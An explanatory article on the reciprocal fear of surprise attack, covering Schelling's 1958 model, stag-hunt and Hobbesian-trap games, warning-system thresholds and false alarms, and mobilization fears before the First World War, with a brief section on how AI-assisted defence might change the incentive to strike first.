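# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack: when expecting a first strike causes one

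## What a preemptive attack is and when fear can cause one

Reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a danger between two armed sides that both prefer peace. If they had to fight, each would gain by striking first, and neither can be sure that the other will hold back. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the problem in 1958 with American and Soviet nuclear forces in mind, and introduced it with this example. A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but one may still shoot for fear that the other will shoot first.

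The burglar does not know that the householder would let him go, and if he thinks the householder means to fire, his own safest course is to fire first. The householder can work this out. Although he is fairly sure the burglar came only for the silver, he now has a reason to shoot, because the burglar may be about to shoot him out of fear. The burglar can follow this reasoning too, which gives him a further reason to shoot, and so on as each man considers what the other expects him to do. Either man could fire and call it self-defence.

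The argument depends on shooting first being a large advantage and on neither man being able to prove his intentions in the second or two available. If both wore armour that would stop the first bullet, each could wait and see. Schelling pointed out that two business partners are in the same position if each could run off with the joint funds. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article on how states that want peace come to threaten one another, adds the example of a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to hold a weapon. Jervis thought this predicament could account for many police shootings of innocent people, though he allowed that racism might play a part. Schelling built a formal model to find out whether two clear-headed people would really reason their way, step by step, into attacking, or would only feel that they must.

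### Preemption, prevention and the advantage of striking first

A preemptive attack is one that a side makes because it believes the other is about to attack and expects to do better by striking first than by being struck first. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egypt in June 1967. A side that starts a preventive war doesn't think an attack is imminent, but it expects its position to worsen over months or years and prefers to fight now. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons at the time, might later acquire them.

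Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, a study of how the First World War began, also distinguishes the two kinds of war by who benefits from moving first. Either side gains by moving first in a preemptive war, while in a preventive war only the side that expects to grow relatively weaker has a reason to hurry, since its rival does better by waiting. Mutual fear therefore arises mainly in preemption, where each government is tempted to move first and knows that the other is too.

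First-strike advantage, a measure of that temptation, is the difference between the result a side expects if it strikes first and the result it expects if its opponent does. Suppose two air forces each have 100 aircraft parked in the open. If the side that strikes first would lose 10 aircraft and the side that waits would lose 80, the advantage is 70 aircraft. Concrete shelters that cut the waiting side's losses to 15 would reduce the advantage to 5. Van Evera traces the incentive to three factors: how secretly a side can mobilize or attack, how far a secret move would shift the ratio of forces, and how much valuable territory the new ratio would let it conquer or defend. If any of these is zero, the incentive disappears. For example, an army that could secretly double its strength would gain nothing from the secrecy if the enemy's trenches could still stop it.

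A large first-strike advantage does not mean that a side wants war. A householder who shoots an armed burglar first does better than one who gets shot, but worse than if the burglar had left. The subject is difficult mostly because attacking can be better than waiting to be attacked and still be much worse than peace.

Governments can also preempt without firing. Mobilization, which means calling up reservists and readying the army for war, takes time, and whoever starts first may gain a lead. Van Evera accordingly distinguishes four classes of preemption by what a side does and what it hopes to forestall:

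- attacking before the enemy can attack;
- attacking before the enemy can mobilize;
- mobilizing before the enemy can attack;
- mobilizing before the enemy can mobilize, of which his example is Russia in 1914.

On this view, a war can be preemptive even if nobody believes there is an advantage in shooting first, as long as governments believe there is one in mobilizing first and the mobilization then leads to fighting.

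First-strike advantage is easily confused with the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to take or destroy what an opponent holds compared with how easy it is to protect it. The trenches and machine guns of the Western Front tipped that balance heavily towards defence. Jervis divides the balance into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defensive forces offsets a dollar the opponent spends on forces for attack, and the answer mainly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better, with existing forces, to attack or to absorb the other side's blow. This second question overlaps with first-strike advantage, and its answer affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

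*Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* defines crisis stability as a state in which the parties have no incentive to preempt or escalate, whether because of mutual deterrence, mutual confidence or something else. Two nuclear powers come close to this state if each has missile submarines the other cannot find, because striking first would not prevent retaliation. In the opposite condition, preemption instability, fear of being struck first can by itself give a side that prefers peace a reason to attack. Usage in the literature is looser. During the Cold War, American and Soviet experts generally equated crisis stability with the absence of incentives for a nuclear first strike. They treated it as one component of "strategic stability", a term that, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, was never clearly defined.

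### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma

Two simple games help separate wars that fear could cause from wars that would come anyway. In the stag hunt, a parable Jervis takes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag only if every man stays at his post. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit catches it, but he likes rabbit less than stag, and he leaves the others with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by accusing the other, no matter what the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent than if both accused.

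The following rankings apply the games to two armed sides. They are from one side's point of view, and the other side's rankings are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | Best outcome in a stag hunt, second best in a prisoner's dilemma | Worst outcome in both games |
| This side attacks | Second best in a stag hunt, best outcome in a prisoner's dilemma | Third best in both games |

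The right-hand column is the same in both games. If the other side is going to attack, attacking is better than not attacking. The left-hand column differs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side would attack even if it knew its opponent would not, because a successful first strike is worth more to it than peace. In a stag hunt, it would not attack such an opponent. A stag hunt therefore has two outcomes in which neither side regrets its choice, peace and war, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

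Reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a stag hunt, in which distrust is the sole cause of war and anything that reliably removes the distrust prevents the war. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, even perfect reassurance would change nobody's choice; only different payoffs or an enforceable agreement could. The question of whether expecting a first strike can cause one therefore arises only when the side that strikes would otherwise have kept the peace.

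Hunters may leave their posts even when they know that everyone prefers the stag. Jervis writes that a hunter may worry that another man has misunderstood the situation, cannot control himself when he sees a rabbit, or doubts some third member of the party. Voicing this worry makes things worse, because it gives the others grounds to doubt him. Planners can also overlook the peaceful outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compares what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but omits the case in which neither builds.

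In Jervis's account, the most important outcome is the worst one, where a side holds back and the other attacks. A hunter who will starve tonight without food may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what they do. Similarly, a state that can survive a surprise attack need not act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat, and so gives its neighbours less reason to be nervous.

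### The security dilemma

Preemption instability is narrower than the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. Jervis uses the term to mean that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbors, but a navy can threaten other countries. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that could do this could also raid coasts and cut other countries off from their trade and colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon against the British. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but says the British often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

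The security dilemma typically leads to an arms race, through years of military spending and shipbuilding. Preemption instability leads to an attack within hours or days because of what each side expects the other to do. Either can occur without the other. The rival navies competed in shipbuilding, but each prepared to defend itself when war came, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications left little to gain from rushing at the enemy's harbours. The householder and the burglar face preemption instability without having had an arms race. The two problems occur together when years of arming produce weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

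### How a few aggressors can frighten everyone else

Hobbes gave a classic early version of this idea in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that when people have no common power over them, distrust, which he called "diffidence", makes it reasonable to overpower others before they become a danger. He added that because some people pursue conquest for pleasure, those who would gladly live within modest bounds must attack too.

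The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, turned that addition into a game. Each side chooses at the same moment whether to attack or hold back. Peace is worth 0 to both. Attacking costs a side *c*, and brings a gain *μ* if the other side has held back. A side that holds back while the other attacks loses *d*, which is larger than *μ*. The authors read *μ* as the motive of greed and *d* as the motive of fear. A side's own *c* then settles which kind of player it is:

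- If *c* is below *μ*, attacking is better whatever the other does. Two such sides are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *c* lies between *μ* and *d*, the side prefers peace with a peaceful opponent and war with an aggressive one. Two such sides are in a stag hunt.
- If *c* is above *d*, the side never attacks.

For example, suppose *μ* = 1, *d* = 10, and one side's *c* is 4. If that side thinks it will be attacked with probability *p*, holding back has an expected value of −10*p* and attacking has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 4. The two are equal when *p* is one third, so the side attacks if *p* is higher, even though it would hold back if it were sure of not being attacked.

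Suppose that each side knows its own *c* but not the other's, and that any value from 0 to 8 is equally likely. One side in eight has a *c* below 1 and is a true aggressor. That one-in-eight risk is enough to make a side with a *c* of 2 attack, since it tolerates a risk of only one in nine. Once every side with a *c* up to about 2.1 attacks, the risk rises to more than one in four, which makes sides with a *c* of up to 3.4 attack too. The limit then rises to 4.8, to 6.4 and finally past 8, so every side attacks, although seven in eight would have kept the peace with an opponent they could trust.

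Sides that would never attack, called doves, keep fear from spreading, but it takes many of them. If *c* can run up to 11, one side in eleven is a dove, and Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that half of all sides still attack. If *c* can run up to 20, half of all sides are doves and only one in eleven attacks.

The players in this version cannot communicate, but letting them exchange messages beforehand can help, even if the messages don't directly affect payoffs and anyone can lie. Baliga and Sjöström show that if *μ* is small enough, so that true aggressors are rare, there is an equilibrium in which such an exchange brings the probability of peace close to one. If aggressors are common, messages do not help. In the equilibrium with messages, peaceable sides announce that they are doves, and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch their opponent off guard. Sides in between announce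 that they are hawks, because above all they want to know what to expect. If both sides send dovish messages, each learns that its opponent is not in the middle group, through which the fear would have spread, so a peaceable side can risk holding back.

This result assumes idealized players who choose once and reason without error, so it cannot show that real wars begin this way. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds little historical evidence that surprise attack, accident or inadvertent escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, has been a primary cause of modern wars. The model does show that fear can cause an attack even when every player is rational and aggressive players are not a majority.

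### Defenders that react faster

AI-assisted defenders, meaning people, organisations or states that delegate some or all of their attack detection or response to AI, could make preemptive attacks either more or less likely. A fast defence may reduce the benefit of surprise. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cyber attackers rely on surprise because a defender with enough warning can typically thwart them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports a similar argument about automated nuclear systems, which would make a first strike less promising by missing fewer incoming attacks and making retaliation more certain. But speed also leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that shorter decision times may raise the risk of error and undermine hotlines, and that fast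 autonomous weapons could endanger the forces a state needs for retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also raises the concern about time, but acknowledges that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational. Similarly, a burglar facing a householder with very fast reflexes has less hope of winning by shooting first, but more reason to fear that a sudden movement will draw fire. Whether such a defender makes a first strike more likely depends on whether the opponent is influenced more by the lower chance of success or by the fear of being attacked by mistake.

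## Schelling's 1958 model: two armed sides with imperfect warning

When the householder and the burglar reason about each other, each further round of "he thinks I think" seems to add to the danger. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American defence think tank RAND, and asked whether two players who calculate correctly would produce it. The paper became chapter 9 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

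Schelling looked for a model with few inputs, in which each side's expectations depend on the other's. He rejected the approach of giving each round of reasoning its own probability: *P*₁ that the other side simply prefers to attack, *P*₂ that it thinks I do, *P*₃ that it thinks I think it does, and so on. The total chance of attack would then be 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…, or about 40% if each of ten rounds carried a 5% chance. He objected that nothing in the situation determines the later probabilities. The player has to guess each one separately, and the series stops wherever the player runs out of time or stamina.

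### When both sides know the risk

Schelling began with a game in which peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and in his example *h* is 0.5.

| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 1 | −0.5 |
| This side attacks | 0.5 | 0 |

This game is a stag hunt, and Schelling assumed that two rational players who can see that peace is best for both will choose it. He then gave each side a fixed probability *P* of attacking even though it has decided not to. This could happen because a leader is irrational or values war more than the payoff table shows, or because someone launches the attack by mistake. Both sides know both values of *P*, so the remaining question is how much each should fear that the other will attack out of fear.

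Suppose *P* is 0.2 on each side. If both decide to hold back, peace lasts with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each side also has a 0.16 chance of surprising the other and a 0.16 chance of being surprised. The expected gain and loss from these cancel out, so each side's expected payoff is 0.64. A side that decides to attack gains 0.5 if the other does not attack, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Holding back is better, and each side knows the other finds it better too, so each side's chance of attacking stays at 0.2.

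If *P* is 0.8 on each side, each gets only 0.04 when both hold back, but a side that attacks alone gets 0.1. Both therefore attack and get 0. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforceable agreement could secure the 0.04 for each side.

The limit between the two cases is easy to find. Against an opponent that has decided to hold back but may attack anyway, a side that does not attack expects (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and one that attacks expects (1 − *P*)*h*. Not attacking is better if

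*P* < 1 − *h*,

where *P* is the opponent's probability. With *h* at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. A side's own *P* does not matter to its choice, because if it is going to attack by mistake, its decision makes no difference.

If either side's *P* is over the limit, both attack. Suppose one side has a *P* of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The steadier side expects −0.14 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The erratic side would have preferred peace, which is worth 0.46 to it against 0.4 for attacking, but it can predict the attack, so it attacks too. As the erratic side's *P* rises to 0.5, the expected payoff falls gradually to 0.25 for the steadier side and 0.55 for the erratic one. Just above 0.5, both sides attack and both payoffs drop to 0.

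Fear can cause a war in this model, but it does not multiply. If the known risk of an unprovoked attack is too small to make either side strike, neither has any reason to fear a strike made out of fear. If the risk is large enough to make one side strike, further rounds of suspicion are not needed to cause the strike. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn. A 10% chance of unprovoked attack at each turn adds up to 52% over seven turns, so in a long enough game the player with the first turn attacks at once, and in a shorter one nobody attacks deliberately. When he kept the total risk constant and divided it among more turns, the number of turns made no difference.

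Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, defined a similar limit in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). A side's "critical risk" is the probability of enemy attack at which it is indifferent between striking and waiting. It equals the payoff gap between peace and striking first, divided by the gap between peace and being struck first. With the payoffs above, it is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. This is lower than one half because Ellsberg assumed the striker would get the full benefit of surprise even if the other side was also about to strike.

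Ellsberg used the idea to criticize a plan to put American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have been slow to launch and kept at fixed, unprotected sites. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a first strike, so they would have done little to deter one. But they would have done great damage if the United States fired first. This would have made waiting worse for the Soviet Union and striking first better for the United States, lowering the critical risk on both sides. Ellsberg thought that mutual fear of attack matters most when both critical risks are low.

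### Giving up the means of surprise

A side can gain by losing its ability to surprise the other, even if it would use that ability only in self-defence. Suppose the steadier side has a *P* of 0.2 and the erratic side a *P* of 0.6. The steadier side expects 0.12 from holding back and 0.2 from attacking, so it attacks. The erratic side foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the steadier side could not surprise its opponent, it would expect 0 from attacking and 0.08 from holding back. It would hold back, the erratic side would know that, and both would be better off. Schelling called the steadier side's hope of catching the other unprepared an "impurity" in its motive of self-defence.

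Schelling extended the point to cases where winning a war is worth more than peace (*h* > 1), so both sides would attack even a peaceful opponent. If a surprise succeeds only with probability *Q*, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth *Qh*, and peace can last as long as *P* is below 1 − *Qh* on both sides. For example, if victory is worth 1.5 and a surprise has a 60% chance of success, attacking is worth 0.9, so peace can last if *P* is below 0.1 on both sides.

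A side may therefore benefit from reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, provided the other side can see that it has done so, or from paying to improve the other side's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a private padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### Nervousness

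Fear feeds on itself if people shoot from nerves rather than calculation. Suppose a burglar and a householder each grow more frightened as the other becomes more likely to fire, and this fright makes them more likely to fire themselves. Each man then sees the other grow more nervous and becomes still more likely to fire.

In a simple version, each man's chance of firing is 5 percentage points plus half of the other's chance. Both chances settle at 10%, twice what they would be without the interaction. If each man adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 50%. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until somebody fires.

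Schelling noted that his version left out the possibility that the burglar has wet ammunition or forgot to load his gun. If both men know this is possible, each has less reason to fire.

Nervousness works poorly as a theory of strategy because a rational player chooses whether to attack, and it is hard to see why he would decide to attack "somewhat more probably" than before. A council could behave this way if its members had different tolerances for danger and attendance depended partly on luck. As the risk from outside grew, more members would vote to attack, and the probability of a majority for attack would rise gradually. But Schelling also wanted an explanation that would work for a single decision-maker, and he found one in the errors of warning systems.

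### Missed attacks and false alarms

A warning system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. Such errors were a current concern in 1958. In late 1957, the US Strategic Air Command had begun putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert (Wilson 2019, *Keynes Goes Nuclear*). In April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviet Union might launch its own nuclear weapons if it couldn't tell whether US bombers sent up on a warning were really attacking.

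Better equipment can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. With given equipment, though, a side has to choose a warning threshold, and lowering it to catch more attacks produces more false alarms. A rational player can therefore become "somewhat more" likely to attack without deciding to attack. When he thinks the danger has grown, he demands less evidence before responding, which makes him more likely to respond to a false alarm.

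In Schelling's model, the warning system has the following properties:

- *R* is the probability that it detects an attack in time to prevent surprise, so 1 − *R* is the probability of a missed attack.
- *B* is the probability that a false alarm sets off a mistaken attack. It depends on *R* through a function *B* = *f*(*R*), which rises with *R*.
- *A* is the probability that the side attacks without provocation or alarm.

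The total probability that a side attacks when it should not is then *P* = 1 − (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). For example, if *A* is 0.10 and *B* is 0.02, *P* is 0.118.

The payoffs change in one respect. A surprise now succeeds only if the victim's system misses it, so attacking a side that holds back is worth (1 − *R*)*h*, where *R* belongs to the victim, and the victim loses the same amount. If the system detects the attack, the two sides fight on equal terms and get 0. Calling one side 1 and its rival 2, the value of the game to side 1 is

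*V*₁ = (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂) + *P*₁(1 − *P*₂)*h*(1 − *R*₂) − *P*₂(1 − *P*₁)*h*(1 − *R*₁).

The three terms are the value of peace, the gain from surprising the rival by mistake, and the loss from being surprised.

### Choosing a warning threshold

Suppose each side observes the other's current settings and adjusts its own in response. Side 1 should lower its warning threshold until the benefit of detecting slightly more attacks equals the harm from slightly more false alarms.

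The benefit is *P*₂*h*(1 − *B*₁) for each unit of extra detection: the rival attacks with probability *P*₂, detection saves *h*, and this matters only if a false alarm has not already started the war. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the rival is doing. If the rival is not attacking, side 1 throws away a peace worth 1 and gets back *h*(1 − *R*₂), the value of a surprise that may or may not succeed. If the rival happens to be attacking, the false alarm is a stroke of luck, because it saves side 1 from a possible surprise that would have cost it *h*(1 − *R*₁) on average. Writing *f*′ for the number of extra false alarms that come with each unit of extra detection, the best setting satisfies

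*f*′(*R*₁) = *P*₂*h*(1 − *B*₁) ÷ {(1 − *P*₂)[1 − *h*(1 − *R*₂)] − *P*₂*h*(1 − *R*₁)}.

Side 1's own *A* has dropped out. Its warning system makes no difference if side 1 is going to attack without provocation, so the risk that it does so should not affect the system's setting.

The expression in curly brackets is positive only if side 1 would still choose peace over a deliberate attack. A side whose best setting falls short of perfect detection therefore does not want to attack. But as the danger approaches the level at which it would attack, the expression shrinks towards zero and the best threshold falls sharply.

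A more alert rival affects side 1 in two opposite ways. The rival's extra false alarms raise *P*₂, which is a reason for side 1 to become more alert too. However, the rival's better detection raises *R*₂, which makes a mistaken attack on it less likely to succeed and therefore more costly. This is a reason to be more careful. Differentiating the formula shows that side 1 responds to a more alert rival by becoming more alert itself if

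*f*′(*R*₂) > *P*₂*h*(1 − *B*₂) ÷ [1 − *h*(1 − *R*₂)].

When two identical sides are both at their best settings, this condition always holds, but only narrowly if *P* is small. This is because the expression in curly brackets in the formula for the best setting then simplifies to 1 − *h*(1 − *R*) − *P*, which differs from the bracket here only by *P*. Mutual aggravation therefore occurs in Schelling's model, but it can be weak. The two sides settle at stable thresholds if the product of their response strengths is less than one, and otherwise each adjustment provokes a larger one.

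The word "multiplier" came from the economics of John Maynard Keynes, in which one person's spending is another's income. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, an extra dollar of investment eventually raises national income by five dollars. Wilson, who interviewed and corresponded with Schelling, shows that Schelling had trained in the 1940s to build Keynesian models and used the same methods to analyse the stability of the two warning systems. The assumption that each side takes the other's settings as given came from Cournot's model of two competing firms. Wilson therefore argues that the idea of stable deterrence owes more to Keynesian economics than to game theory, even though Schelling's paper opens with a payoff table.

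### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Schelling's. Suppose *h* is 0.5 and *B* = 0.1*R*². A detector set to catch half of all attacks then has a 2.5% chance of causing a mistaken attack, and one set to catch every attack has a 10% chance. The two sides are identical, and each chooses its best setting given the other's.

| False alarms | Unprovoked attack (*A*) | Detection (*R*) | Mistaken attack (*B*) | Value to each side |
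|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*R*² | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.006 | 0.892 |
| 0.1*R*² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.023 | 0.774 |
| 0.05*R*² | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.033 | 0.758 |
| 0.02*R*² | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.778 |
| No warning system | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.810 |

Between the first two rows, the chance of an unprovoked attack doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. In response, both sides roughly double their detection rate, and the chance of a mistaken attack almost quadruples.

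Hardly any of this increase comes from the two sides frightening each other. If side 2 had become more dangerous but left its detector at the old setting, side 1 would have raised its detection rate to 0.486, slightly more than the 0.476 it chooses when both adjust. At the new settings, an increase of one percentage point in one side's false alarms leads the other to add only about 0.06 points. The two effects described above almost cancel out, because the rival's better warning makes a mistaken strike worse for the side that launches it. In this example, if *A* were zero on both sides, there would be no real danger to start the fear, so each would do best to switch its detector off, and no mistaken attack would occur.

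### Why a better detector can make both sides worse off

The third row shows the results for a detector that gives half as many false alarms as the original at any given detection rate. If both sides had kept their old detection rate of 0.476, the value to each would have risen from 0.774 to 0.792. Instead it falls to 0.758, because each side responds to the lower false-alarm rate by raising its detection rate so much that mistaken attacks become more common.

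Improving the detector further eventually helps. With false alarms at 0.02*R*², both sides detect every attack and cannot become more sensitive, so the improvement reduces mistaken attacks instead. But the gain over the original detector is tiny, and it appears only once a detector set to catch every attack causes a mistaken one less than 2.3% of the time. The detector in this family that gives the lowest value, 0.751, is a fairly good one, which causes a mistaken attack 3.7% of the time when set to catch every attack.

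For *A* = 0.10, the highest value in the table comes from having no warning system. When the two sides are identical, the chance of gaining from surprise and the chance of losing from it cancel out, and the value to each is (1 − *P*)². Better detection does not appear in this expression because it protects one side at the other's expense, while a false alarm damages both.

Each side would nevertheless install a detector if it could. With no detectors, each side's value is 0.81. If one side alone acquired the original detector, its value would rise to 0.823 and its rival's would fall to 0.745. The rival would then do better to acquire one too, and both would end at 0.774. Schelling recognized this as a prisoner's dilemma. He found the same outcome when each side knows what equipment the other has but cannot observe its threshold, since each can work out the threshold the other will choose.

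He also warned that some improvements in warning systems are "perverse" because they lead both sides to accept more false alarms. In the text, he attributes this to improvements that raise the marginal cost of detection. But in his formula, as in the example, the harm comes from lowering that cost, which tempts each side to lower its threshold.

The case against warning systems depends on strong assumptions. One is that the chance of an unprovoked attack is fixed, so good detection never discourages an aggressor. Another is that the victim of a surprise attack loses exactly what the attacker gains. A real victim may lose much more, and detection would then benefit the two sides taken together. A third is that a mistaken attack is as likely to achieve surprise as a planned one. The model also covers a fixed period, although false alarms accumulate with time while missed attacks occur only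 if somebody attacks.

Even within the model, peace sometimes requires a warning system. If *h* is 1.2 and neither side has one, each would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful. If the systems detect more than one attack in six, the expected prize falls below 1, and peace becomes possible when *P* is small enough.

### Agreements about thresholds

If the two sides are identical, both would gain from agreeing to be less alert, and when *h* is below 1, the best agreement in the model would abolish warning systems. If one side is much more likely than the other to attack without provocation, the less dangerous side may prefer to keep some warning, and the more dangerous side might have to compensate it for giving that warning up. Such compensation would be awkward to negotiate, since few governments would admit to any chance of launching an unprovoked attack.

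Enforcement is a harder problem because an inspector can examine a radar station but cannot see how long a government will wait to be sure, or what risks it will accept in an emergency. The threshold depends on decisions that nobody has yet made. Any breach that had an effect would cause a war, after which demanding damages would be useless. Inspectors might be able to see that a side had no warning system at all, but if *h* is above 1, abolishing warning systems would itself make attack the better choice.

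Schelling concluded that the two sides may have to work on things they can observe. They could agree to spend more on warning systems, and the richer side might pay to improve the other's, so that the other side would be less anxious and less prone to false alarms. This remedy needs care because, as he cautioned, some improvements can backfire. The two sides could also build forces that could not launch a surprise attack, even if those forces were more vulnerable to one. In the next chapter he discussed how to protect the forces each side would need to retaliate.

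### When the doubts are private

Throughout the model, each side knows the probability, *P*, that the other will attack without provocation. Schelling assumed this deliberately, to avoid having to specify what each side guesses about the other's *P*, what it thinks the other guesses about its own, and so on without end. But the assumption also stops fear from multiplying in his opening game. If both sides know that *P* is 0.01, they know that neither has reason to attack out of fear.

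Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, removed it. Their game is about whether to build new weapons, though they note that it can also describe a decision to attack. It has the structure described earlier: attacking costs a side *c*, which only that side knows, and brings a gain *μ* against a peaceful opponent, while a side that holds back against an attacker loses *d*. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of all sides whose cost is *c* or less. Fear spreads to every side, however rare the true aggressors are, if

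*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*.

A side with a cost of *c* that expects everyone with a lower cost to attack faces an attack with probability *F*(*c*), so it expects to lose *F*(*c*)*d* by holding back. If this loss is at least *c*, the small extra temptation *μ* makes it attack. The same then applies to the side with the next higher cost. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition.

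It can hold when almost nobody is aggressive. In the earlier example, *d* was 10 and costs ran evenly from 0 to 8. If *μ* is 0.1 instead of 1, only 1.25% of sides are true aggressors, yet everybody still attacks in the only equilibrium. If low costs are rarer, with *F*(*c*) = (*c*/8)², and *μ* is 1, true aggressors make up slightly more of the sides, at 1.6%, but there is an equilibrium in which only the 2.3% of sides with a cost below about 1.2 attack. The number of aggressors matters less here than the number of sides that are nearly aggressors, because when those sides attack out of fear, they give others more reason to attack.

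One side can break the chain by making its cost public. In the example with evenly spread costs and a *μ* of 0.1, if everyone can see that one side's cost is at least 0.23, there is an equilibrium in which that side holds back, and its opponent does too unless it is one of the few true aggressors. The side whose cost is known has no incentive to strike over a 1.25% risk, and its opponent knows this.

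Baliga and Sjöström point out that talking beforehand, which can help in their game, does not solve the problem if the danger comes from false alarms. A side that sincerely wants peace may still have a faulty warning system.

Even tiny private doubts can be dangerous when no side is known to be aggressive. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) studied two groups that repeatedly decide whether to attack each other. Each group has a very accurate but imperfect estimate of what peace is currently worth, and does not know the other's estimate. Suppose each attacks if its estimate is below some cutoff. A group whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff must then act on a roughly 50% chance that the other's estimate is lower and that the other will attack, however small the errors are.

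For a single round with Schelling's payoffs, this means that 0.5 must be less than 1 − *h*, so peace survives only if *h* is below 0.5. Schelling's value for *h*, 0.5, is exactly on that boundary. If both sides knew exactly what peace was worth and had no other reason to expect an attack, peace would survive at any *h* below 1.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel separate two motives for attack. The predatory motive is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive is what it gains by attacking an opponent that is also attacking. If everything is common knowledge, whether peace can last depends only on the predatory motive. If two equally armed sides have slight private doubts, peace lasts only if the gain from staying at peace instead of striking first is greater than the gain from fighting a simultaneous war instead of being struck first.

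More weapons can therefore undermine peace even though they make war worse for everyone. Suppose peace is worth 1, striking first 0.4, simultaneous war 0 and being struck first −0.4. Peace is worth 0.6 more than striking first, which exceeds the preemptive motive of 0.4. New weapons then reduce the three war payoffs to 0.3, −0.3 and −1.2. Striking a peaceful opponent becomes less attractive, but the preemptive motive grows to 0.9 and exceeds the 0.7 advantage of peace. Weapons have the opposite effect when they are so destructive that firing first gains little. The authors suggest that this may be why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

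The model leads to a similar conclusion about unequal strength. If one side is far stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain from launching one. Inequality can therefore preserve a peace that two equal sides would break, as long as the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable.

A more threatening opponent does not always make a side more likely to attack. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that aggression encourages aggression when the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large. Under other conditions, a side that expects aggression is more inclined to back down, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

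## July 1914: mobilization and the belief in the offensive

The First World War is the best-known case of a war that people blame on the fear of moving second. On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot and killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia sided with Serbia, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France, Belgium and Britain. Game Theory 101's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of World War I* gives the usual explanation, that everyone preferred peace to war but nobody was willing to let someone else attack first. If that is right, the July crisis was a stag hunt in which distrust caused the war.

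Van Evera noted in 1984 that the strategists who called the war preemptive, including Schelling and Jervis, had not made clear whether or how this was true. He examined the events of late July to find out who had moved early and why. His critics dispute how large a role fear played, and some doubt that Germany preferred peace.

### Why a lead of a few days seemed to matter

Most soldiers in a continental army of 1914 were civilians until the government called them up. They had served two or three years as conscripts, then gone home as reservists. When the order came, they reported to a depot, collected a uniform and a rifle, and boarded a train for the frontier, on a timetable that staff officers had written long before. This system allowed an army to multiply its strength in two weeks. According to Brewminate's *Europe before 1914 and the Great War*, Prussia had combined conscription, staff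 planning and railways in this way during the wars of German unification, and other countries copied the system.

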